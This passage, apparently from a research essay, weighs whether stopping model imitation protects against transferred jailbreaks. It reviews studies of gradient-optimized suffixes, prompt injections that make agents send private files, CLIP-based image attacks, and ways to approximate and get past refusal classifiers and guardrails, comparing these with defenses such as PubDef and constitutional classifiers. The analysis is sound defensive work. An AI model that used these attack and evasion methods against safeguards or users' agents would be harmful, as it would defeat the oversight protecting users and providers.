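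PaLM 2 offers one check, because Google made it and Vicuna's training was on ChatGPT's answers. The Vicuna suffix worked on PaLM 2 almost as often as on GPT-3.5, at 31.7% against 34.3%. But Zou and colleagues gave PaLM 2 eight chances to produce a harmful answer and GPT-3.5 only one. If the eight answers were independent, a rate of 31.7% would correspond to

1 − (1 − 0.317)^(1/8) ≈ 4.7%

for a single answer. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure lies somewhere between 4.7% and 31.7%. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers could have made a large difference or hardly any.

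Later results from other surrogates count against the explanation. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search on two of Meta's chat models. Attacks developed on Llama 3 8B worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 46.8% of the time, and those developed on Llama 2 7B worked 57.3% of the time. Both rates are higher than the 34.3% from Vicuna, though they used a later version of GPT-3.5 and different requests, and their results varied a lot between runs. GPT-3.5 seems to have been easy to jailbreak with attacks developed on several public models.

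The attacks from Llama 3 also worked on Vicuna, but only 17.8% of the time. So for at least 29 of every 100 requests, the attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 and failed on Vicuna. If Vicuna were a close copy of GPT-3.5, one would expect more of the same attacks to work on both.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix optimized on Vicuna succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. The Vicuna explanation predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-3.5 Turbo were simply the weakest target.

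As a better test, Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on those models improved. They did try Llama models trained on Claude's outputs, and suffixes from these had the highest average success across a group of closed models, but the average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack. Shah and colleagues later found that surrogates trained on Claude's answers were the most useful for attacking ChatGPT, so Claude's answers may make good training data for reasons unrelated to copying the target. I think Vicuna's history explains some of the success in 2023, but less than GPT-3.5's weak safety training does.

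### Suffixes that fail on other models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) reports that attacks transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models whose safety training used examples of good answers were much easier to jailbreak than those trained with preference optimization, which compares pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Vicuna learned from example conversations, so a successful attack on a model like it is weak evidence that the attack would work on models with stronger safety training.

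Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, studied why suffixes fail on closed models. On the surrogate, a suffix shifts the model's focus away from the words that reveal harmful intent. On the target, the focus returns to those words, and the model refuses. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the surrogate's weights, which is consistent with Zou and colleagues' observation that a longer search can make transfer worse.

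Training a surrogate on the target's answers might reduce this problem if it led the surrogate to focus on the same words as the target. But an attacker could also look for attacks that depend less on the particular features of any one model, which requires no imitation.

### Transfer to newer models

The most careful recent test concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a user's AI agent reads. If the agent obeys, it might send the attacker one of the user's private files. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, trying to get a forbidden answer out of the model.

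In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) developed injections with a gradient search on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, then tested them on seven other models without further search. Some injections were for one task and others were meant to work across many.

| Model | Injections for one task | Injections for many tasks |
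|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

Hofer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which they confirmed by checking, for example, whether the email had been sent. This test is stricter than asking another model whether an answer looks harmful.

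The sample was small. It covered 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, all chosen because the injection had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. With four injections per pair and six trials of each, every percentage rests on about

20 × 4 × 6 = 480 trials.

Trials of the same pair are not independent. The 7.7% for Gemini is about 37 successes, which could have come from two of the 20 pairs. The difference between the Qwen models and most of the others is much too large to be chance.

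Hofer and colleagues also found that the gradient added little. When they replaced it with random suggestions for which tokens to change, the search did about as well on Qwen3-4B, succeeding roughly 33% of the time compared with 25% with the gradient. The random version still used the surrogate to score each suggestion, so the attacker still needed a model they controlled.

These results may not carry over to jailbreaks, because an agent learning to ignore instructions from the wrong source isn't the same as a model learning to refuse harmful requests, and a successful injection must produce a correct action. *SlotGCG* (2026) is less reassuring about jailbreaks. It describes universal attacks developed on Vicuna and tested on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with success rates comparable to or above those that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023. The version of Vicuna used is older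 than both models and can't have learned from their answers, so if the result holds up, direct imitation of these targets doesn't explain it.

Attacks that start from readable jailbreaks also transfer better than bare suffixes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, trained a model to write jailbreaks, then refined them with a gradient search on an open Qwen model. The refined prompts worked 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The readable prompts may account for most of this success, but we can't tell how much the gradient search contributed without the unrefined prompts' success rates on the same three models. Angell and colleagues' finding that persona-based jailbreaks transfer well suggests that the starting prompts mattered a lot.

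All three those targets came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Newer models may resist more, but the 2026 results don't show a steady decline in attack success, because they differ too much in what the attacker starts from and how the researchers define success.

### Relatives of the target

Qwen3-4B worked fairly well as a surrogate for larger Qwen3 models, and some companies that sell closed models also publish open ones. Google, for instance, sells Gemini and publishes Gemma. An attacker might hope that an open model from the same company would work nearly as well as an imitation of the closed one.

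Attacks don't always transfer well between models in the same family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares attacks on four generations of Gemma. Attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation used to develop them, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. These attacks came from an evolutionary search, so gradient-optimized ones might transfer differently.

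The same study shows how a loose definition of success can inflate a baseline. When attacks moved to a different generation, Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 failed to refuse about half the time, but most of what they wrote was harmless. An early version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful transfer, which would have made public relatives look like excellent surrogates.

Because model generations differ, attackers who rely on imitation might have to repeat it after every major release, and each repetition gives the provider another chance to notice them. Attackers who use public models don't have this problem, though they still have to find new attacks when the old ones stop working.

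### Better attacks from the same surrogate

Attackers can also raise the baseline by improving the search instead of the surrogate. Yang and colleagues showed this by changing the loss. Gradient searches usually look for an input that makes the surrogate begin its answer with one exact sentence. But a model can comply in many ways, and that sentence may be unnatural for the model under attack.

Suppose the sentence has four tokens, and the surrogate gives the first three a probability of 90% each but the fourth, a line break, only 20%. The loss is

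−3 log 0.9 − log 0.2 ≈ 0.32 + 1.61 = 1.93,

so the line break accounts for more than 80% of it. The search will spend most of its effort on getting the surrogate to format its answer in a particular way. Another model may prefer a different format, and the effort does nothing to make the attack work there.

Yang and colleagues loosened the loss so that it no longer penalized such differences. With Llama 3 8B as the surrogate, they tested both versions on 200 harmful requests:

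| Model | Usual loss | Looser loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (surrogate) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% |

Average success on the targets rose 2.7-fold, but so did success on the surrogate. The new attacks may therefore have worked more often on both without transferring any better. With Llama 2 7B as the surrogate, the looser loss also improved transfer. Average success on the targets rose 2.4-fold, from 20.5% to 49.9%, while success on the surrogate rose about 1.5-fold, from 50.8% to 77.8%.

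On GPT-4, success more than doubled but stayed low. This is still a larger relative gain than the roughly 50% that Angell and colleagues got from imitation with their middle pair of models. The two experiments used different targets and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an attacker might do better by improving the search than by collecting 52,000 answers.

An attacker could both imitate the target and use a better search. Yang and colleagues did not train their surrogates on any target's answers, so their results leave open whether a better search makes imitation less useful or multiplies its effect. If a better search removes the surrogate's quirks from the attack, a closer surrogate should matter less. If it mainly succeeds more often, attackers who imitate the target would benefit as much as those who don't.

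### Public encoders and closed models that read images

Attackers who use images seem to need an imitation least. A chat model that accepts images has an encoder, a part that turns a picture into numbers. Several encoders are public, including versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained to match pictures with their captions. An attacker can slightly change the pixels of one picture until CLIP represents it much like another, then test whether a closed model makes the same mistake.

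Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, did this with three public CLIP encoders and ten commercial models. They compared their method with M-Attack, an earlier method that used the same encoders. The results for three of the models and the average of all ten were:

| Target | M-Attack (2025) | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
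| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten | 36.2% | 77.1% |

M-Attack had a reported success rate above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 in 2025. Its rates here are much lower, but a better method more than doubled the average with the same surrogates, so the drop may not mean that public surrogates no longer work well against newer models. The two sets of tests also may not be strictly comparable.

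Nie and colleagues got this improvement partly by using several of the encoders' later layers, whereas earlier methods had matched pictures only at the final layer. They compared public encoders with open chat models and found that the two sometimes resembled each other most closely at a layer before the final one. They also varied the encoders at random during the search and favored changes that worked consistently, so that the attack depended less on any one encoder.

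Halving the largest permitted change to a pixel lowered the attack's average success on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. Asking a model to reason for longer didn't reliably protect it, and high-effort reasoning raised the attack's success against GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%.

Combining public surrogates also helps attackers. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) examines images that lead AI agents to disregard price limits. Attacks built on either of two public models alone worked on GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, while attacks built on both worked 41% of the time. Adding two more models raised this only to 45%. These figures are rounded, and the paper presents them as descriptive. It also reports success rates of 82% on a standard CLIP encoder and 39% to 52% on three alternatives, so using an encoder unlike the public ones might give a provider some protection.

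Attackers could also choose surrogates to suit the target. *DART* (2026) describes a method that learns how well attacks transfer between pairs of models and uses this to select public surrogates for a given closed model. A well-chosen public model could give attackers some of the benefit of training a copy.

In most of Nie and colleagues' tests, though, success means only that the closed model describes the wrong picture. A judge model compares that description with a description of the picture the attacker intended, and the attack succeeds if the similarity score is above 0.5. The same images can affect safety, for instance when a company uses such a model to screen pictures, but describing a street as a market doesn't require the model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

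For image jailbreaks, public surrogates have been much less successful. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, developed one image on an open Qwen model and attached it to many harmful requests. On three small commercial models, the requests succeeded 32% of the time on average with the image and 20% without the attack, so more than half of the successes might have occurred anyway. Success was 26% with the image and 24% without it on GPT-5, and 20% with it and 30% without it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the percentages for the small models, each model was probably tested on only about 50 requests, so differences of this size could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the image helped against the stronger models.

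Imitation may not fill this gap, since text answers reveal little about how the target represents images internally.

### Two readings of a low baseline

If attacks built on public models rarely work, an attacker may need an imitation. Suppose attacks from a public model succeed 2% of the time and attacks from a good imitation 30%. A perfect defense against imitation would then remove 28 of the 30 percentage points, a far larger share than in any of the translation experiments. The Qwen results make this somewhat plausible, since injections worked 22% to 36% of the time on close relatives of the surrogate and hardly ever on GPT-5. But Qwen3 models share a developer and probably much of their training data, and an imitator can't get all of that from a target's answers.

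The baseline may instead be low because the target resists attacks well, in which case a closer surrogate would change little. Imitation raised the transfer rate by half for Angell and colleagues' middle pair, but the same increase would raise a 2% success rate only to 3%. Mu and colleagues also saw a small gain when imitation based on 20,000 answers from GPT-4o mini raised the success rate of their gradient search on that model from 0% to 2%. At such rates, an attacker would probably use another method. Some attacks refine their wording by querying the target directly, without a surrogate.

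Other methods matter because an attacker will choose whichever works best. If one of them succeeds 10% of the time, raising the success rate of surrogate attacks from 2% to 3% barely helps the attacker, so the provider gains almost nothing by preventing that rise.

I find the second reading more likely for bare suffixes against the strongest models. Imitation could matter more where the baseline is moderate. A 50% relative increase on the 17.5% that Wu and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5 would add almost nine percentage points. Where the baseline is already about 77%, as with misdescribed images, a perfect copy could add at most about 23 points. Baselines alone can't settle this. Someone would need to train a surrogate on a current closed model's ordinary answers and compare it with the same surrogate without that training.

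### Imitations that anyone can download

Newer imitations may be much more capable than Vicuna. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Moonshot publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K2.5. If the accusations are right, an attacker may be able to download a partial imitation of Claude without querying Claude.

The closest experiments use small models that researchers trained for the purpose, namely Zou and colleagues' Llama models and Shah and colleagues' surrogates. Nie and colleagues included models from two of the companies that Anthropic named, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M3, but only as targets. The images they used in their attacks worked 79.7% of the time on Kimi K2.5 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. These similar rates don't show that Kimi resembles Claude, because the images were made using CLIP and also worked on many unrelated models.

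A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the same search on a model whose developer allegedly copied Claude and on a similar model with no such history, then try both sets of attacks on Claude and on another company's model. The second target is necessary because the first surrogate might just be better for finding attacks in general. Suppose its attacks succeed 12% of the time on Claude and 7% on the other company's model, while attacks from the second surrogate succeed 8% and 6% of the time. The first surrogate's advantage is four points on Claude and one point on the other model, so about

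(12 − 8) − (7 − 6) = 3 points

would be specific to Claude. Even that estimate assumes that the two surrogates differ in no other way that matters for Claude.

There are reasons to expect a small effect, even if Claude's answers made up much of the training data. Anthropic says the imitators concentrated on Claude's most valuable skills, and answers that show those skills may reveal little about when Claude refuses. The developer may also have added its own safety training afterwards, or added so little that the model rarely refuses, which would make it a poor surrogate. By the time the weights are public, Anthropic may have replaced the version of Claude that supplied the answers.

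If the effect turned out to be large, preventing further imitation would protect only future models. Anthropic couldn't take back weights that people had already downloaded, and an attacker could keep using them to search for jailbreaks as long as the results worked on the current Claude.

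## Does preventing imitation protect more than other safeguards?

A provider can train the target to withstand attacks developed on public models, or check its inputs and outputs with a separate classifier, instead of trying to degrade the surrogate.

### Training against attacks from public models

Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks generated with public models could reduce undefended image classifiers to 0% accuracy. They then trained new classifiers on such attacks, paired with the correct labels, and published the method, PubDef, in October 2023.

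They treat the choice of surrogate as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the provider picks a classifier to deploy. The provider wants high accuracy on the attacked images and the attacker wants low accuracy. In the simplest version, the provider has trained each classifier against attacks from just one public model. Here is an invented example:

| | Accuracy on attacks from public model 1 | Accuracy on attacks from public model 2 |
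|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, trained against model 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Classifier B, trained against model 2 | 50% | 90% |

If the provider always deploys classifier A, the attacker uses public model 2 and accuracy is 50%. If the provider picks A or B at random for each image, accuracy averages 70% whatever the attacker does. For four real public models and four classifiers, Sitawarin and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 73.0% when both sides use their best strategies.

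But a provider can also train one classifier against all four public models. It correctly labeled 90.4% to 96.3% of attacked images, depending on which of the four the attacker used. There is no known efficient way to find the best strategy in this larger game, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a rule of thumb. They sorted public models into four groups by how their developers had trained them, and trained against one from each group where they could. Leaving out certain groups lowered accuracy under attack by around 30 points, while training against all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one.

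They then tested each classifier against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 algorithms, and reported its accuracy under the most damaging one:

| Image collection | Undefended: ordinary / attacked | Standard adversarial training: ordinary / attacked | PubDef: ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
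| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

Standard adversarial training, which uses attacks computed on the classifier's own weights, prepares the classifier for a stronger attacker but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images much more than PubDef does. The best attack still fooled PubDef classifiers on roughly 8% of the CIFAR-10 images they would otherwise have labeled correctly, 33% for CIFAR-100 and 20% for ImageNet, compared with 100% for undefended classifiers.

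PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 combinations. The others lowered accuracy by at most another 1.7 to 7.6 points, so attacks from different public models seem to have a lot in common. A provider may not need to guess which public model an attacker will choose.

An attacker who had the defended classifier's weights could still reduce its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used no surrogate but sent 1,000 queries reduced accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues also concede, though they didn't test it, that a well-funded attacker could have the target label a training set, use it to build a private surrogate and perhaps get around the defense.

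PubDef could therefore make preventing imitation more valuable. Attacks built on public models already succeed every time against the undefended classifiers, so a copy can't improve on them. Against PubDef on CIFAR-10, those attacks succeed about 8% of the time, while a perfect copy would be as useful to an attacker as the weights and could raise that to 100%. In that extreme case, preventing imitation would lower the success rate by about 92 percentage points. Real copies are imperfect, so the true figure is lower, but nobody has measured it.

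### A similar approach for language models

*Snare* (2026) describes a defense that changes a chat model by training a small set of additional weights. Suffixes optimized on the original models often worked on those models but never on the modified versions. The surrogate was the target itself before the modification, which is a closer match than an imitator could expect to achieve, so a small change in the right place can affect whether an attack transfers more than overall similarity does.

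Suffixes optimized on the modified models also failed on those same models. This suggests that an attacker would gain little even from a perfect copy, at least with this kind of search. But the result doesn't show whether a surrogate trained on a modified model's answers would produce suffixes that work.

The method might also make public models less useful as surrogates. Suffixes found on a modified Llama 3 8B worked 61.4% less often, in relative terms, on other open models. But the other two models tested showed no consistent reduction, and an attacker could keep using older, unmodified public models.

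### Checking requests and answers separately

Constitutional classifiers, the external safeguard that Angell and colleagues recommended, are built from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn such a list into thousands of example questions and answers, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate gets too high.

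A gradient search on a copy of the main model doesn't account for the classifiers, so an input it finds will get past them only by luck. The output classifier checks the answer, not the strange text that the search added to the request, and a more successful jailbreak produces a more obviously harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues say the output classifier mitigates gradient-optimized suffixes, while the input classifier is meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

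The main automated test of Anthropic's classifiers used 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, made with techniques left out of the classifiers' training. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they succeeded 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The attempts were mostly rewordings, translations, ciphers and known tricks, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers stop attacks developed on a surrogate model.

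The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been due to chance. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by hired testers, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its robustness is weak evidence that a system customers would accept could hold up as well.

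Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the checks much cheaper. Their final system screens everything with a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the main model computes anyway. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier, which considers the request and answer together. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious failures found / testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
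|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious failure is a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last design has the lowest rate, but one failure is too few to be sure it is the most robust. If it failed at the oldest design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The drop in extra computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1%.

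Determined people have found universal jailbreaks for some earlier versions.

One refusal in 2,000 requests is a low average rate, but most of those refusals go to people who ask about chemistry or biology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its classifiers were deliberately cautious and would sometimes block harmless requests. It sent flagged biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports an update that cut these switches by about 85% in testing.

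### Copying the safeguard

An attacker might try to imitate the safeguard instead of the model. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues studied this for refusal training in *Targeting Alignment* (2025). They proposed that safety training creates a kind of classifier inside a chat model that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. They approximated this classifier in four open models by training a simple predictor on activations from partway through each model.

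They scored the predictors with F1, a measure that counts both missed refusals and false alarms:

F1 = correct / (correct + ½ (missed + false alarms)),

where "correct" means correctly predicted refusals. A predictor that catches 80 of 100 refusals and raises 20 false alarms scores 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. All four models' predictors passed 0.80 with only the first fifth of the model's layers.

Attacks were harder to predict than ordinary requests. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that the predictor had to use over half of Llama 2's layers before more than 90% of the jailbreaks that worked on the full model also worked on the predictor. Jagielski and colleagues saw a similar gap with copies of image classifiers.

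Attacks developed on a predictor that used half of Llama 2 succeeded on the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks developed directly on the full model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so the 70% probably includes some harmless answers. For three of the four models, success peaked when the predictor used about 60% of the layers. They suggest that later layers add information unrelated to safety. Attacking a predictor is also easier because the search only has to change "refuse" to "comply", not produce a particular sentence.

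All of this required the models' weights. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that an outsider can closely approximate a filter separate from the model by observing the filter's decisions.

The probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final design also makes the filter less separate from the model, because it uses the main model's activations. It contributes 55% of the final score for traffic that reaches the second stage. If imitation gives a surrogate similar activations, the surrogate might help an attacker predict what the probe will miss. The attacker would still need to know what the probe flags, and would still face the separate classifier. Nobody seems to have tested whether imitating the main model helps against such a probe, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the two kinds of defense as independent.

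### Is a filter easier to hide?

A filter reveals much less per query than a chat model does. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, while a decision to allow or block a request conveys at most one bit of information. If the filter blocks a share q of requests, the average is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is only about 0.006 bits when q is 0.05%. An imitator can learn faster by asking about borderline cases, but those are the requests most likely to attract attention. Someone imitating the main model can ask about bread.

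The decision itself is harder to hide, because customers notice when they don't get an answer. A provider could hide it by silently substituting a weaker model's answer, but Anthropic's experience suggests that customers won't accept this. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, explains that Fable 5 openly switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for requests flagged as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, while another category of safeguards worked silently. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted on June 11, Anthropic apologized for the invisible safeguards, called its choice to hide them "the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make them visible. It had made that choice partly because people can probe visible safeguards, which therefore take longer to make robust.

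Whether users can see which model answered also affects imitators. If they can see that Opus 4.8 answered a question, they can discard the answer. Otherwise, their surrogate learns partly from the wrong model, and its jailbreaks might transfer less often. But hiding the model would also leave an honest customer flagged by mistake not knowing why they got a worse answer.

Customers rarely need the filter's exact scores and thresholds, so a provider can hide them more easily. Retraining the filter from time to time would also make an attacker's copy of it outdated.

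### The options compared

The table lists these safeguards alongside the main defenses against imitation. The measured effects come from different kinds of models and attacks, so they aren't a ranking.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Measured effect on transferred attacks | Cost to users | Adaptive attacker tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered translations | What the surrogate learns | Success fell from 38% to 27% | Slightly worse and slower translations | No |
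| Text classifiers that return only labels | What the surrogate learns | Success fell by 8 to 15 points | No probabilities | No |
| Altered reasoning traces from chat models | What the surrogate learns | Unknown | Often less accurate or less readable output | Yes, but only for how capable the copy becomes |
| Query limits and bans for chat models | How many answers the surrogate learns from | Unknown | Delays, identity checks and some wrongful blocks | Not for transfer, though real imitators replaced banned accounts |
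| PubDef, for image classifiers | The target | Success of the best attack fell from 100% to between 8% and 33% | 0.2 to 5.3 points of accuracy | Partly: the attacker chose the best of 264 attacks but had no private copy |
| Constitutional classifiers for chat models | Requests and answers | Unknown; success of mixed jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% in 2025 | About one refusal in 2,000 requests and 1% more computing in 2026 | Yes, by testers who knew the general design in 2025 |

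PubDef has the largest measured effect on transferred attacks, but only for images. For chat models, the best evidence is for external classifiers. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them, but nobody has published a separate figure for attacks transferred from a surrogate model.

A good external classifier also reduces what a provider can gain by preventing imitation. An attack has to get the target to comply and then get the answer past the classifier, so

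attack success = chance that the target complies × chance that the classifier misses it.

Suppose the target complies with 30% of attacks optimized on an imitation and 20% of attacks optimized on a public model. Without a classifier, preventing imitation lowers the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points. If a classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers in both cases, preventing imitation lowers the success rate from 1.5% to 1%, or by half a point. Preventing imitation removes a third of the successful attacks with or without the classifier, but that is a much smaller number of attacks when the classifier is in place.

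That calculation applies only where there is a classifier. The systems that Sharma and Cunningham and their colleagues tested cover weapons capable of mass harm, and Fable 5's visible safeguards also cover cybersecurity and distillation. For other harmful requests, such as help with a romance scam, the main model's refusal training may be the only safeguard. Preventing imitation could matter more for these requests, since a poorer surrogate might yield fewer working jailbreaks on any subject. But extending a classifier to fraud might also work, and would stop jailbreaks developed on public models too.
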